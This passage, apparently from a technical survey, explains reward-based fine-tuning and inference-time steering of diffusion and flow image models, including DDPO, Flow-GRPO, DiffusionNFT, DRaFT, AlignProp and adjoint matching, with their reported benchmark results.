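By the recursion, the denominator makes these probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply the probabilities of the steps from noise to image, each soft value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. If the sampler also reweights the starting noise by exp(λ V_T(x_T)), the only remaining factors are the base probabilities, a constant and exp(λ r(x₀)), so the finished images follow p* exactly. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states this as its central theorem and takes it from an earlier tutorial, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion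 Models* (2024).

Suppose the next step leads to state A or state B with equal probability. From A, the finished image gets a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and from B it always gets 1. The average reward is 1 either way. At λ = 1, however, the soft value of A is log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43, compared with 1 for B, so the ideal step leads to A 61% of the time. A chance of a very high reward raises the soft value. If the reward of 2 is an error, the ideal step moves towards that error before the defect is visible.

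### Learning the ideal step or approximating it

Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights to approximate the ideal step. When the steps are small, the ideal step is approximately the base model's Gaussian with its mean moved by σₜ² λ ∇Vₜ₋₁, a shift in the direction that raises the soft value fastest. Fine-tuning can learn this shift because it changes the mean μ_θ. Uehara and colleagues give the standard reinforcement learning objective as the final reward minus β times the sum of the KL divergences between the new and old denoising steps.

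Penalizing changes to the sampling steps can produce a different optimum from penalizing the change in finished images. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the distribution of the starting noise unchanged, whereas the exact solution reweights it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to p(x₀, x_T) · exp(λ r(x₀) − λ V_T(x_T)), where the V_T term adds an unwanted dependence on the starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so V_T(x_T) equals r(x₀), the two terms cancel, and the optimum is the base model. They fix this by adding enough noise early in sampling during fine-tuning that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. V_T is then the same for every start, and the target is p* again. For diffusion models, this means using Ho and colleagues' original sampler. After training, the model can go back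 to deterministic sampling.

Many methods for flow models instead penalize changes in the velocity. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) points out that this controls the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images only indirectly, since the penalty applies even if the model reaches the same distribution by a different path.

Steering instead estimates the soft value during generation. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible completion, and *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) calls the soft value generally intractable. The estimate that takes the least computation is the reward of the predicted clean image, r(x̂₀). For state A in the example, x̂₀ would be a blend of an image that scores 0 and one that scores 2, and the reward of that blend could be almost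 any value. Steering can also finish several images from the same state and average their exponentiated rewards, but this multiplies the number of network runs.

A third option is to train a network that predicts the value directly from the noisy latent. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) does this by joining the early layers of a generator to the later layers of a reward model, which took about 10 GPU-hours for one pair of models. It trains the network on the ordinary expected reward because training on the soft value was less stable. The two values are nearly equal when λ times the spread in rewards is small. They differ in the example, where the ordinary expected reward would be the same for A and B.

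### When sampling from the target is feasible

Better estimates can't always solve the problem, because for some rewards there is probably no efficient way to sample from p*. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) analyzes rewards of the form r(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx, where x is a list of d numbers, such as an image's latent, A is a matrix and b is a vector. The paper assumes that the algorithm has a perfect diffusion model of p, and counts it as efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with d.

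If A is zero, the reward is linear, like a reward for overall brightness, and sampling is always efficient. The sampler needs only the base network. At each noise level, it evaluates the network at a shifted input and adds a fixed vector to the output, which gives the exact denoising direction for the tilted distribution.

Sampling from the tilted distribution can be intractable even when the reward depends only on how close one weighted sum of the numbers is to a set value. Such a reward is a negative quadratic that depends on a single direction, so A has rank 1. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The base model assigns each number to a group by a coin flip, and the reward is −(d + 5) times the squared difference between the two sums. Both are easy to compute. If an equal split exists, the tilted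 distribution puts at least 200/201 of its probability on equal splits, so an efficient sampler would solve the partition problem. That would give efficient randomized algorithms for every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The result also limits fine-tuning, because training a model and then sampling from it is another way to sample from the tilted distribution.

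Positive quadratics give high reward when such sums are large in magnitude, whether positive or negative. If the quadratics involve only a few directions, sampling is efficient because the target is a mixture of linearly tilted distributions. The running time grows exponentially with the number of directions, and the problem becomes intractable again if that number is unlimited.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular image generator is hard to steer. The rank-1 proof also relies on enormous coefficients in A. It doesn't exclude an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of those coefficients, although Moitra and colleagues think one is unlikely. The positive results are limited too, because a real network makes errors, which may be small on the images the base model usually produces and larger on those that are likely under the tilted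 distribution. A reward model such as HPSv3 is also far from quadratic, so the efficient algorithms don't cover it.

Feasibility also depends on how the objective measures distance from the base model. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far images have to move. The optimal procedure is then to generate an image x with the base model and replace it with the image y that maximizes the reward minus a penalty for the distance between x and y. Negative quadratic rewards become tractable under this objective, while positive ones that involve many directions can still be intractable. The Wasserstein optimum can also include images that the base model would never have produced, whereas the KL optimum changes only how often each of the base model's images appears.

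## Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It isn't obvious how to do this for diffusion models, because no one can compute the exact probability of a finished image. Each method below addresses this problem differently.

### Weighting images by their reward

The simplest way to fine-tune with a reward is to keep the ordinary training loss and give well-scored images more weight. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 with their good-or-bad labels. Their reward model takes CLIP's vectors for an image and its prompt and predicts the label as a number between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). For each image labeled good, they also wrote altered prompts, such as "green dog" for a picture of a red dog, and trained the reward model to pick out the original prompt. This extra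 training made it more accurate on new images and on prompts with new objects.

They then fine-tuned the generator with the loss

L(θ) = −E_generated[r(x, c) · log p_θ(x | c)] − κ · E_captioned[log p_θ(x | c)]

The first average is over images from the original model, and the second, weighted by κ, is over 625,000 ordinary captioned images. In practice, the usual denoising loss replaces −log p_θ.

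The captioned images were important for keeping the output realistic. Lee and colleagues measured realism with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The original model scored 14.0. Fine-tuning on the labeled images alone raised this to 26.6. Adding unlabeled generated images and the captioned ones brought it down to 16.8, while the average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.79. Nine people then compared the original and fine-tuned models on each of 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven thought the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better. But some of its images had oversaturated colors or duplicated objects, and images for the same prompt sometimes varied less.

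Much of the gain was available without fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest rewards. The fine-tuned model beat these images on matching the prompt by at least seven votes in 20% of comparisons and lost by that margin in 10%. On image quality, it won 3% of comparisons and lost 20%.

This method is limited by training on a fixed set of images from the original model. The generator can learn to imitate the best of them, but the reward function never scores the new kinds of images the generator starts to produce. Black and colleagues tried alternating between generating and training, with two weightings, one exponential in the reward and one that discarded the lowest-scoring images. More frequent alternation helped up to a point and then made results worse. They also note that the denoising loss is only a bound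 on the log-probability, so weighting it by the reward optimizes the expected reward very approximately.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

The probability of a single denoising step is exact, because each step draws from a Gaussian. Two projects from 2023, Black and colleagues' DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) and *DPOK* (2023), independently used this to describe image generation as a series of decisions:

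- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the partly denoised image xₜ.
- The action is the next image, xₜ₋₁.
- The policy, which gives the probability of each action, is the denoising step p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c).
- The reward is r(x₀, c) after the last step and zero before it.

The standard policy gradient then tells us how to change the weights to raise the expected reward:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

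Since log p_θ is −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ‖² / 2σₜ² plus a constant, increasing it moves the predicted mean μ_θ towards the state xₜ₋₁ that the sampler drew, which differs from the mean by random noise. Training therefore moves the means in the direction of the noise if the finished image scored well, and in the opposite direction if it scored badly. Most of the noise had nothing to do with the score, and its effects average out over many images, while the helpful noise coincides with high rewards more often than chance.

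Training moves the model away from bad images only if their rewards are negative. Black and colleagues therefore subtract from each reward the running mean for its prompt, then divide by the running standard deviation for that prompt. The result is called the advantage, A.

Generating images is expensive, so it helps to use each batch for several updates. DDPO generates 256 images per round and makes four updates with them. After the first update, however, the images come from a slightly older version of the model. The importance ratio corrects for this:

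ρₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

This correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ too much. DDPO uses the remedy from PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which is to maximize

min( ρₜ A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip limits ρₜ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When A is positive, there is nothing more to gain once ρₜ reaches 1 + ε, so the update stops making that step more likely. When A is negative, it stops at 1 − ε. Black and colleagues needed an ε of only 0.0001, much smaller than in other uses of PPO.

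With classifier-free guidance, training only the prediction that uses the prompt made the images deteriorate quickly after the first round, possibly because the guidance weight no longer suited the changed model. Training the guided prediction, which combines the predictions made with and without the prompt, solved this.

These experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. DDPO reached higher rewards than the weighting method for the same number of scored images, whether the reward favored small files, large files or high aesthetic scores. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and training only on the prompt of a dolphin riding a bike would have provided none, because the original model never drew one. Black and colleagues trained on 45 animals and three activities together, and the dolphin images improved because the model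 had learned to draw other animals on bikes.

DPOK adds the KL penalty from the previous section. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions of finished images can't be computed, but it is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. DPOK penalizes that sum:

J(θ) = E[r(x₀, c)] − β · E[ Σₜ KL( p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ‖ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ) ]

The fine-tuned and original models' denoising steps are Gaussians with the same variance, so each KL term is ‖μ_θ − μ‖² / (2σₜ²), where μ_θ is the fine-tuned model's mean and μ is the original model's mean.

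DPOK fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, training a separate model for each of four prompts. Reinforcement learning and a reward-weighted method each used 20,000 images, and human raters preferred the reinforcement learning results for both quality and fit to the prompt. Without the penalty, some images had oversaturated colors. Black and colleagues later trained a single model on the same four prompts with no penalty and reported higher scores than DPOK. A penalty was therefore not needed to raise the reward, but the comparison doesn't show whether it keeps images good in other ways.

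### Adding randomness to flow models

DDPO and DPOK depend on the random noise in each step, which the deterministic sampler of a flow-matching model doesn't add. There is then no deviation to reinforce, and the ratio ρₜ no longer comes from a simple formula. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues solved this by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one during training. The plain step replaces x with x − Δt · v_θ. The new step is

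x ← x − Δt · [ v_θ + (σₜ² / 2t) · ε̂ ] + σₜ √Δt · ε, with ε̂ = x + (1 − t) · v_θ

Here ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise in x, and ε is fresh noise. The step removes slightly more of the estimated noise than the plain step, then adds fresh noise to compensate. When the steps are small, the images at every noise level follow the same distribution as before, so the model doesn't need retraining to use the new sampler. With 40 steps, images from the two samplers look equally good.

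The amount of noise is σₜ = a · √(t / (1 − t)), where a is adjustable. At a = 0.1, the model explored too little and the reward rose slowly. The reward rose faster as a increased to 0.7, the value Liu and colleagues chose, but raising a to 1.0 gave no further speedup. With much more noise, the images became so poor that they all scored zero and training failed.

Each step is now Gaussian, so the importance ratio, clipping and KL penalty work as in DDPO and DPOK. The KL penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the new and original velocities.

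### Comparing images within a group

The name comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm for language models. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards, which saves the memory that the second network would need. The advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

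Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the model generates four images, which contain four, three, two and one. Liu and colleagues' counting reward is 1 minus the relative error in the count, so the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is 0.28, which gives these advantages:

| Giraffes drawn | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
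| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.34 |

Training makes every denoising step of the first two images more likely and every step of the last two less likely. The image with three giraffes has the wrong count but scores above the group's average, so training still reinforces it. If all four images had the right count, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

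Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, even if a learned reward model can't reliably rank images that similar. When a group's images are nearly equal in quality, errors in the reward can therefore influence training as much as real differences in quality do in other groups.

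Generating images takes most of the computation in this kind of training, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40. The 10-step images have blurred details and shifted colors, but since all the images in a group share these defects, their relative rewards are still informative. Training ran more than four times faster and reached the same final reward. Five steps gave no consistent further gain. After training, the model goes back to 40 steps and the deterministic sampler.

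### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for three rewards, with 24 images per group. For GenEval, they generated training prompts with the benchmark's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, even if the objects were in a different order. They used more prompts from the categories where the original model was weak, mainly positions and counts. For prompts about positions and colors, images received part of the reward for showing the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or color.

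The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. In a separate experiment, they trained on 60 kinds of objects and tested on 20 others:

| GenEval category | Before | After | Before, new objects | After, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colors | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
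| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Matching colors to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The model evidently learned something general about positions and counts, since most of the improvement carried over to objects it had not trained on. The improvement carried over less well to larger counts. Training on requests for two to four objects raised accuracy on requests for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48, so more than half of those images were still wrong. Five or six objects is also far fewer than the 12 to 30 at which Yue and Vance found that models almost always fail.

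The reward in these experiments comes from the same object-detection program that computes the GenEval score. A score of 0.95 therefore shows that the model became very good at satisfying this detector. If the detector accepts some wrong images, training reinforces them and the benchmark counts them as correct. The test with new objects has the same weakness.

The T2I-CompBench++ benchmark gives more independent evidence because it uses different objects and relationships. Fine-tuning raised the same model's scores there from 0.285 to 0.545 on 2D spatial relations, from 0.374 to 0.447 on 3D spatial relations, and from 0.593 to 0.675 on counting. Scores for colors and shapes rose by about 0.04 each, while the score for texture fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724. So the improvement is real, but it is smaller than on GenEval and greatest for the skills that the reward measured.

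For lettering, the reward was based on edit distance. Accuracy on new prompts, again measured by the reward itself, rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The third reward was PickScore, which rose from 21.7 to 23.3. For each reward, Liu and colleagues checked for side effects by running other scorers on a set of general prompts. After GenEval training, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03 and the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25. These figures come from models trained with the KL penalty. Without it, both scores were much lower.

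Flow-GRPO also outperformed three other methods at the same group size: reward weighting, training on only the best image in each group, and training on pairs of the best and worst images. It still outperformed them when they regularly generated new images with the updated model.

A remaining weakness is that every denoising step for an image gets the same advantage, although the early steps determine the layout and the late ones only the details. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several later attempts to fix this. Some branch a partly denoised image into several finished ones, which helps show which steps affected the reward. Others assign rewards to intermediate steps, which requires a good way to score them.

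### Training on noised images instead of sampling paths

Flow-GRPO requires a particular random sampler and must store every intermediate state of every image. Zheng and colleagues removed both requirements in DiffusionNFT (negative-aware fine-tuning). Their method generates finished images with any sampler and scores them. It then adds noise to those images and trains the network to predict the velocity, as in the original training. This resembles Lee and colleagues' approach, except that DiffusionNFT also learns from low-scoring images.

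For each prompt, the method subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by a scaling factor, and maps the result to a number r between 0 and 1, so that an average image gets 0.5. We can think of r as the probability that the image belongs to a positive set rather than a negative one. Let v be the correct velocity for the noised image, v_old the prediction of the model that generated it, and v_θ the prediction of the model in training. The loss is

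r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

with v⁺ = v_old + b · (v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − b · (v_θ − v_old)

The number b is a fixed setting. The two predictions v⁺ and v⁻ lie at equal distances on opposite sides of v_old, so anything that moves v⁻ towards the image's velocity moves v_θ away from it. For a single noised image, setting the derivative to zero gives the v_θ with the lowest loss:

v_θ = v_old + ((2r − 1) / b) · (v − v_old)

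With b = 1, an image with r = 1 pulls the prediction all the way to the image's velocity, as in ordinary training. An average image, with r = 0.5, leaves the prediction where it was. An image with r = 0 pushes it the same distance in the opposite direction. A smaller b makes both moves larger. Zheng and colleagues set b to 1, or to 0.1 when they wanted the reward to rise faster.

When the researchers removed the negative term, the rewards collapsed almost immediately. They note that this differs from language models, for which training only on good outputs works fairly well. Training also depended on how quickly the model that generates the images was updated to match the one in training. Copying the new weights after every round made training fast at first but then unstable, while updating too slowly held back progress. The researchers therefore began with fast updates and slowed them as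 training went on.

DiffusionNFT doesn't use classifier-free guidance, without which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.24 on GenEval. It raised this score to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations. Part of that gain restores what guidance would have provided, since the same model starts at 0.63 with guidance. The final score is still higher than Flow-GRPO's 0.95, and reaching it took much less training time.

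Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards, first PickScore, CLIPScore and a version of HPSv2, then GenEval and lettering as well. It scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on lettering. On ImageReward, which wasn't among the five, it scored 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the original model with guidance. But ImageReward was trained on the same kind of human comparisons as PickScore and HPSv2, so it may share some of their errors.

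### Centered reward distillation

In DiffusionNFT, the old model that serves as the reference keeps moving along with the new one. Over many rounds, the generator can drift far from where it started, which gives it more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. Zhu and colleagues address this with the rearranged formula for the reward-tilted distribution p* from the previous section:

r(x) = β · log( p*(x) / p(x) ) + β · log Z

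If we knew Z, we could train the model until β times its log-probability ratio matched the reward of every image. Z is too hard to compute, but it is the same for all images with the same prompt, so we can remove it by subtracting the group's average from both the rewards and the scaled log-ratios. For example, if two of these images have rewards of 1 and 0.5, their scaled log-ratios should differ by 0.5, whatever Z is. The training loss is the squared difference between the centered rewards and the centered, scaled log-ratios.

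The log-ratios also have to be estimated, so Zhu and colleagues add noise to each image and compare how accurately the new model and the reference predict the velocity. If the new model has the smaller error, it probably assigns the image a higher probability than the reference does.

To limit drift, one method uses separate models for generating images and for the reference, and the reference changes more slowly. The method also adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. The new model runs without guidance, but the penalty compares it with the original model's guided predictions because the unguided ones are much worse. The penalty is weaker for images with low rewards, which leaves the model freer to correct them.

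They compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with one model trained on GenEval and another on lettering. ImageReward, which no model trained on, served as a check on general prompts:

| Model | GenEval | ImageReward after GenEval training | Lettering | ImageReward after lettering training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
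| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Centered reward distillation | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Comparing DiffusionNFT's very low scores in the last column with the first row is misleading, because DiffusionNFT started from the original model without guidance, which has an ImageReward of −0.58 according to Zheng and colleagues. Lettering training lowered that score only a little, and GenEval training raised it by more than a point. Training on the lettering reward did not give the model the general image quality that guidance normally provides, whereas centered reward distillation got that quality from its penalty. Centered reward distillation didn't beat Flow-GRPO on ImageReward, but Zhu and colleagues found that it trained considerably faster.

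### A more reliable limit on each update

Other work in 2026 kept the step-by-step approach of Flow-GRPO and changed how it limits updates. In Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, the argument is that clipping the importance ratio is a poor way to keep the new model close to the old one. Suppose an update moves the mean of a denoising step by a total distance d. The ratio for a sampled step then satisfies

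log ρ = (d/σ) · z − d² / 2σ²

where z is a random number from a standard bell curve. The second term is exactly the KL divergence between the two versions of the step, with a minus sign. The first term is pure chance, and for small updates it is much larger.

For example, if the mean moves by 0.1σ, the KL divergence is 0.005 for every sample. With ε = 0.1, about a third of the ratios still fall outside the limits of 0.9 and 1.1 because of the random noise in each sample. Larger moves also skew the ratios downward. If the mean moves by a full σ, about 65% of the ratios are below 0.9 and only 28% are above 1.1. Clipping then blocks most updates that make the steps of bad images less likely, but allows most updates that reinforce good images, even though the model has moved too far.

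Flow-DPPO calculates the KL divergence directly as ‖μ_θ − μ_old‖² / 2σ². This adds almost no computation, because training already computes both means. The method blocks an update only if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further. Ping and colleagues report higher rewards at the same divergence from the original model and less loss of other abilities. Training also remained stable when they reused each batch of images several times, which made clipping perform worse.

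### Learning from several specialized models

A model for general use has to satisfy several rewards at once. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-OPD*, added four rewards one after another to Flow-GRPO training and measured what happened to the earlier skills:

| Rewards so far | GenEval | Lettering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| + lettering | 0.89 | 0.91 |
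| + PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| + DeQA (technical image quality) | 0.73 | 0.83 |

By the end, the model had lost about two thirds of its gain on GenEval. Fang and colleagues conclude that adding up rewards is fundamentally unsuitable for many goals, because the updates for different rewards conflict. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest this conclusion is too strong, since their model reached 0.94 and 0.91 after training on five rewards. Zheng and colleagues used a different algorithm and trained on the preference scores first and on GenEval and lettering last, whereas Fang and colleagues added the preference score after those two. The order may explain part of the difference.

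Flow-OPD avoids the conflict by training a separate teacher for each reward with Flow-GRPO and then combining the teachers in one student model. The student starts either as an average of the teachers' weights or as a model trained on their images. It then generates images with the random sampler, and each prompt goes to the teacher that specializes in that type of task. At every denoising step, the student's reward is the negative KL divergence between its step and the one the teacher would take from the same state. The divergence is proportional to the squared difference between their velocities.

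The student thus learns how good each step was, while Flow-GRPO gives only one score for the whole image. Because the student generates the images, the teachers correct it in the states it reaches. Another teacher, which isn't tied to any task, guides the student on all prompts to preserve the general look of the images.

Fang and colleagues report 0.92 on GenEval and 0.94 on lettering for a single student model, about 10 points better overall than Flow-GRPO with combined rewards. The student matched its teachers on their own tasks and sometimes surpassed them. This stage doesn't use the original reward functions, so if a teacher has learned to exploit an error in its reward, the student learns to imitate that.

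## Fine-tuning with reward gradients or directly on preference pairs

The reinforcement learning methods above use only the reward function's scores, but a reward model such as ImageReward also has a gradient with respect to the image. For a 512 × 512 image, the score is a single number, while the gradient contains 786,432 numbers, one for each color value of each pixel. Several methods backpropagate this gradient through the sampler to update the generator's weights. Others train the generator directly on pairs of images that people compared, without training a reward model.

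### Gradients through one denoising step

Xu and colleagues published the earliest of these methods, ReFL (reward feedback learning), together with ImageReward. With a 40-step sampler, a training round goes as follows:

1. Starting from a prompt and random noise, the sampler runs to a randomly chosen step among the last ten, without storing anything for gradients.
2. At that step, the network runs once more, this time with gradients, and the sampler jumps straight to the predicted clean image x̂₀.
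3. The decoder turns x̂₀ into pixels, and ImageReward scores them.
4. The gradient of the score flows back through the reward model, the decoder and that one run of the generator. Only the generator's weights change.

ReFL treats the partly denoised image xₜ as a constant, so the gradient never reaches the earlier steps. The method uses late steps because ImageReward's scores reliably separated good images from bad ones only after step 30. Always using the last step made training unstable. To slow overfitting, Xu and colleagues also mixed in the ordinary denoising loss on captioned images.

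Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had people rank the results for 466 prompts written by real users. ReFL's images beat the original model's in 58.8% of comparisons, while images from Lee and colleagues' reward weighting, trained with the same reward model, did so in 39.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the method's weights, which lie between 0 and 1, so the model still learns to imitate bad images, though less strongly.

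### Gradients through the whole chain

Two other projects from 2023 ran the sampler to the end and scored the finished image. One is DRaFT, from Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. The other is AlignProp, from Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. The weights θ act at every step, so the full gradient is a sum over steps:

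∇_θ r(x₀) = Σₜ (∂r/∂x₀) · (∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁) · (∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ)

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on one denoising step. The middle factor describes how a change at that step affects the finished image, and it is a product of matrices, one for each remaining step.

To compute these derivatives, the program needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of GPU memory for one image, so a chain of 50 steps would take about 1 TB. Both projects reduce this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and gradient checkpointing. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, so that training changes about 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million. That halves the memory, to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing then stores only part of the intermediate results and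 recomputes the rest during the gradient calculation by running the network again. This takes more computation but reduces the total to 15 GB.

Besides the memory problem, gradients can grow too large as they pass back through the chain of steps. If each step enlarged the gradient by 10%, fifty steps would enlarge it 117-fold. Clark and colleagues observed that gradients explode as the chain gets longer, and limiting their size helped only partly. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) reports the same growth on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and proposes a shortcut that keeps the gradient's size stable at any depth.

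A simpler remedy is to backpropagate through only the last K steps of the chain. The evidence on the best K conflicts. Clark and colleagues got the best reward for a given amount of computation with K = 1, and when they optimized the aesthetic score, results worsened as K rose above 10. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that backpropagating through the full chain made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs, but they solved this by drawing K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. After 100 epochs with HPSv2 as the reward, random K scored an average of 3.30, compared with 2.91 for K = 1 and 3.14 for K = 10. Xu and colleagues had bad results with the last step, but Clark and colleagues' K = 1 version slightly outperformed ReFL. The best K probably depends on settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, which differed between the projects.

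K = 1 works even though the last step can only change fine details, because the same network runs at every step and a change learned at the last step affects the others too. Clark and colleagues confirmed this by switching the LoRA weights on for only part of the chain, and found that the weights also had to be active early in sampling to get the full effect.

DRaFT-LV, the most efficient version of DRaFT, adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, repeats the last denoising step, and sums the gradients over several such repetitions. With two repetitions, it learned about twice as fast as plain K = 1 and used about 10% more computation.

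### How much the gradient helps

Training with reward gradients was far faster than the reinforcement learning of the time. Clark and colleagues raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. On four A100 GPUs, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that DDPO needed about 23 hours to reach. Both comparisons are with DDPO as it was in 2023 and measure the same reward that the methods optimized.

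Prabhudesai and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare images from models trained on HPSv2, collecting 500 responses per question. The workers preferred AlignProp's image quality in 82.4% of comparisons with DDPO and 79.2% of comparisons with the original model. They preferred its fit to the prompt in 63.6% and 65.6%, respectively. Reward gradients improved looks more than accuracy, as expected with a reward model that is poor at detecting wrong counts and positions. Accuracy can still improve noticeably on some prompts. A model that Clark and colleagues trained on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time.

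Neither method's basic objective has a KL penalty. Clark and colleagues tried adding one and tried stopping early, but preferred to multiply the LoRA weights by a number below 1 after training. This moves the model smoothly back towards the original, and users can adjust the number without retraining.

### Rewards without a gradient

The chain of derivatives starts with ∂r/∂x₀, so the reward must be differentiable with respect to the pixels. An object count isn't, as explained above, and neither is a person's click. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, notes that a network trained to imitate people does have a gradient, so it can be used in their place.

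Some rules have similar substitutes. For file size, Clark and colleagues ran a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewarded images that changed little when compressed. To remove people from pictures of a farmers' market, they used an object detector's confidence scores and box areas instead of a yes-or-no answer. LaSRO, which the survey describes, trains a network to imitate a non-differentiable reward in latent space. Training the generator on the substitute adds another possible source of error, and gradient-based training exploits such errors very effectively, as a later section shows.

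### Adjoint matching

ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp push the reward up and rely on various means to keep the model from going too far. Adjoint matching, from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, aims instead at the reward-tilted distribution p*. To reach p*, as shown earlier, each denoising step has to shift the base model's mean in the direction that raises the soft value fastest. Adjoint matching estimates this direction from the reward gradient. For a flow-matching model, a training round works like this:

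1. Generate an image with the current model, adding noise of size σₜ = √(2t/(1 − t)) at each step, and store the latents. This "memoryless" schedule makes the finished image independent of the starting noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the scaled reward at the finished image, g₀ = λ∇r(x₀).
3. Carry this gradient back along the stored latents, one step at a time, using the derivatives of the *base* model's denoising step. This gives a vector gₜ for every latent.
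4. Train the network, by squared error, to predict the velocity v_base − (t/(1 − t)) · gₜ at each latent.

Because the sampler subtracts the velocity, subtracting a multiple of gₜ from the velocity moves the image towards higher reward. The target is always the base model's velocity plus a correction whose size depends on λ, so there is no separate penalty term. gₜ varies from one sampled path to the next, and a network trained with squared error learns its average. At the optimum, this average is λ times the gradient of the soft value.

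Control theory calls a gradient carried backwards in this way an adjoint. The exact adjoint would also include the derivatives of the correction the network has learned so far. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues noticed that these terms average to zero at the optimum, so they dropped the terms and called the result the lean adjoint. It takes less computation and leads to the same optimum. Memory use also stays manageable, because training treats the latents and the vectors gₜ as constants. However, *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) stresses that the lean adjoint doesn't give the true gradient of the objective before training reaches the optimum.

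Flow-GRPO's sampler adds noise of size a · √(t/(1 − t)), and Liu and colleagues chose a = 0.7. The memoryless schedule corresponds to a = 1.41, about twice as large. By this analysis, Flow-GRPO's penalized optimum still depends somewhat on the starting noise and differs from p*. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that fine-tuning must use the memoryless schedule for the model to sample from p* with arbitrary noise schedules afterwards. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* derives a version of the loss for other schedules, which lack this guarantee.

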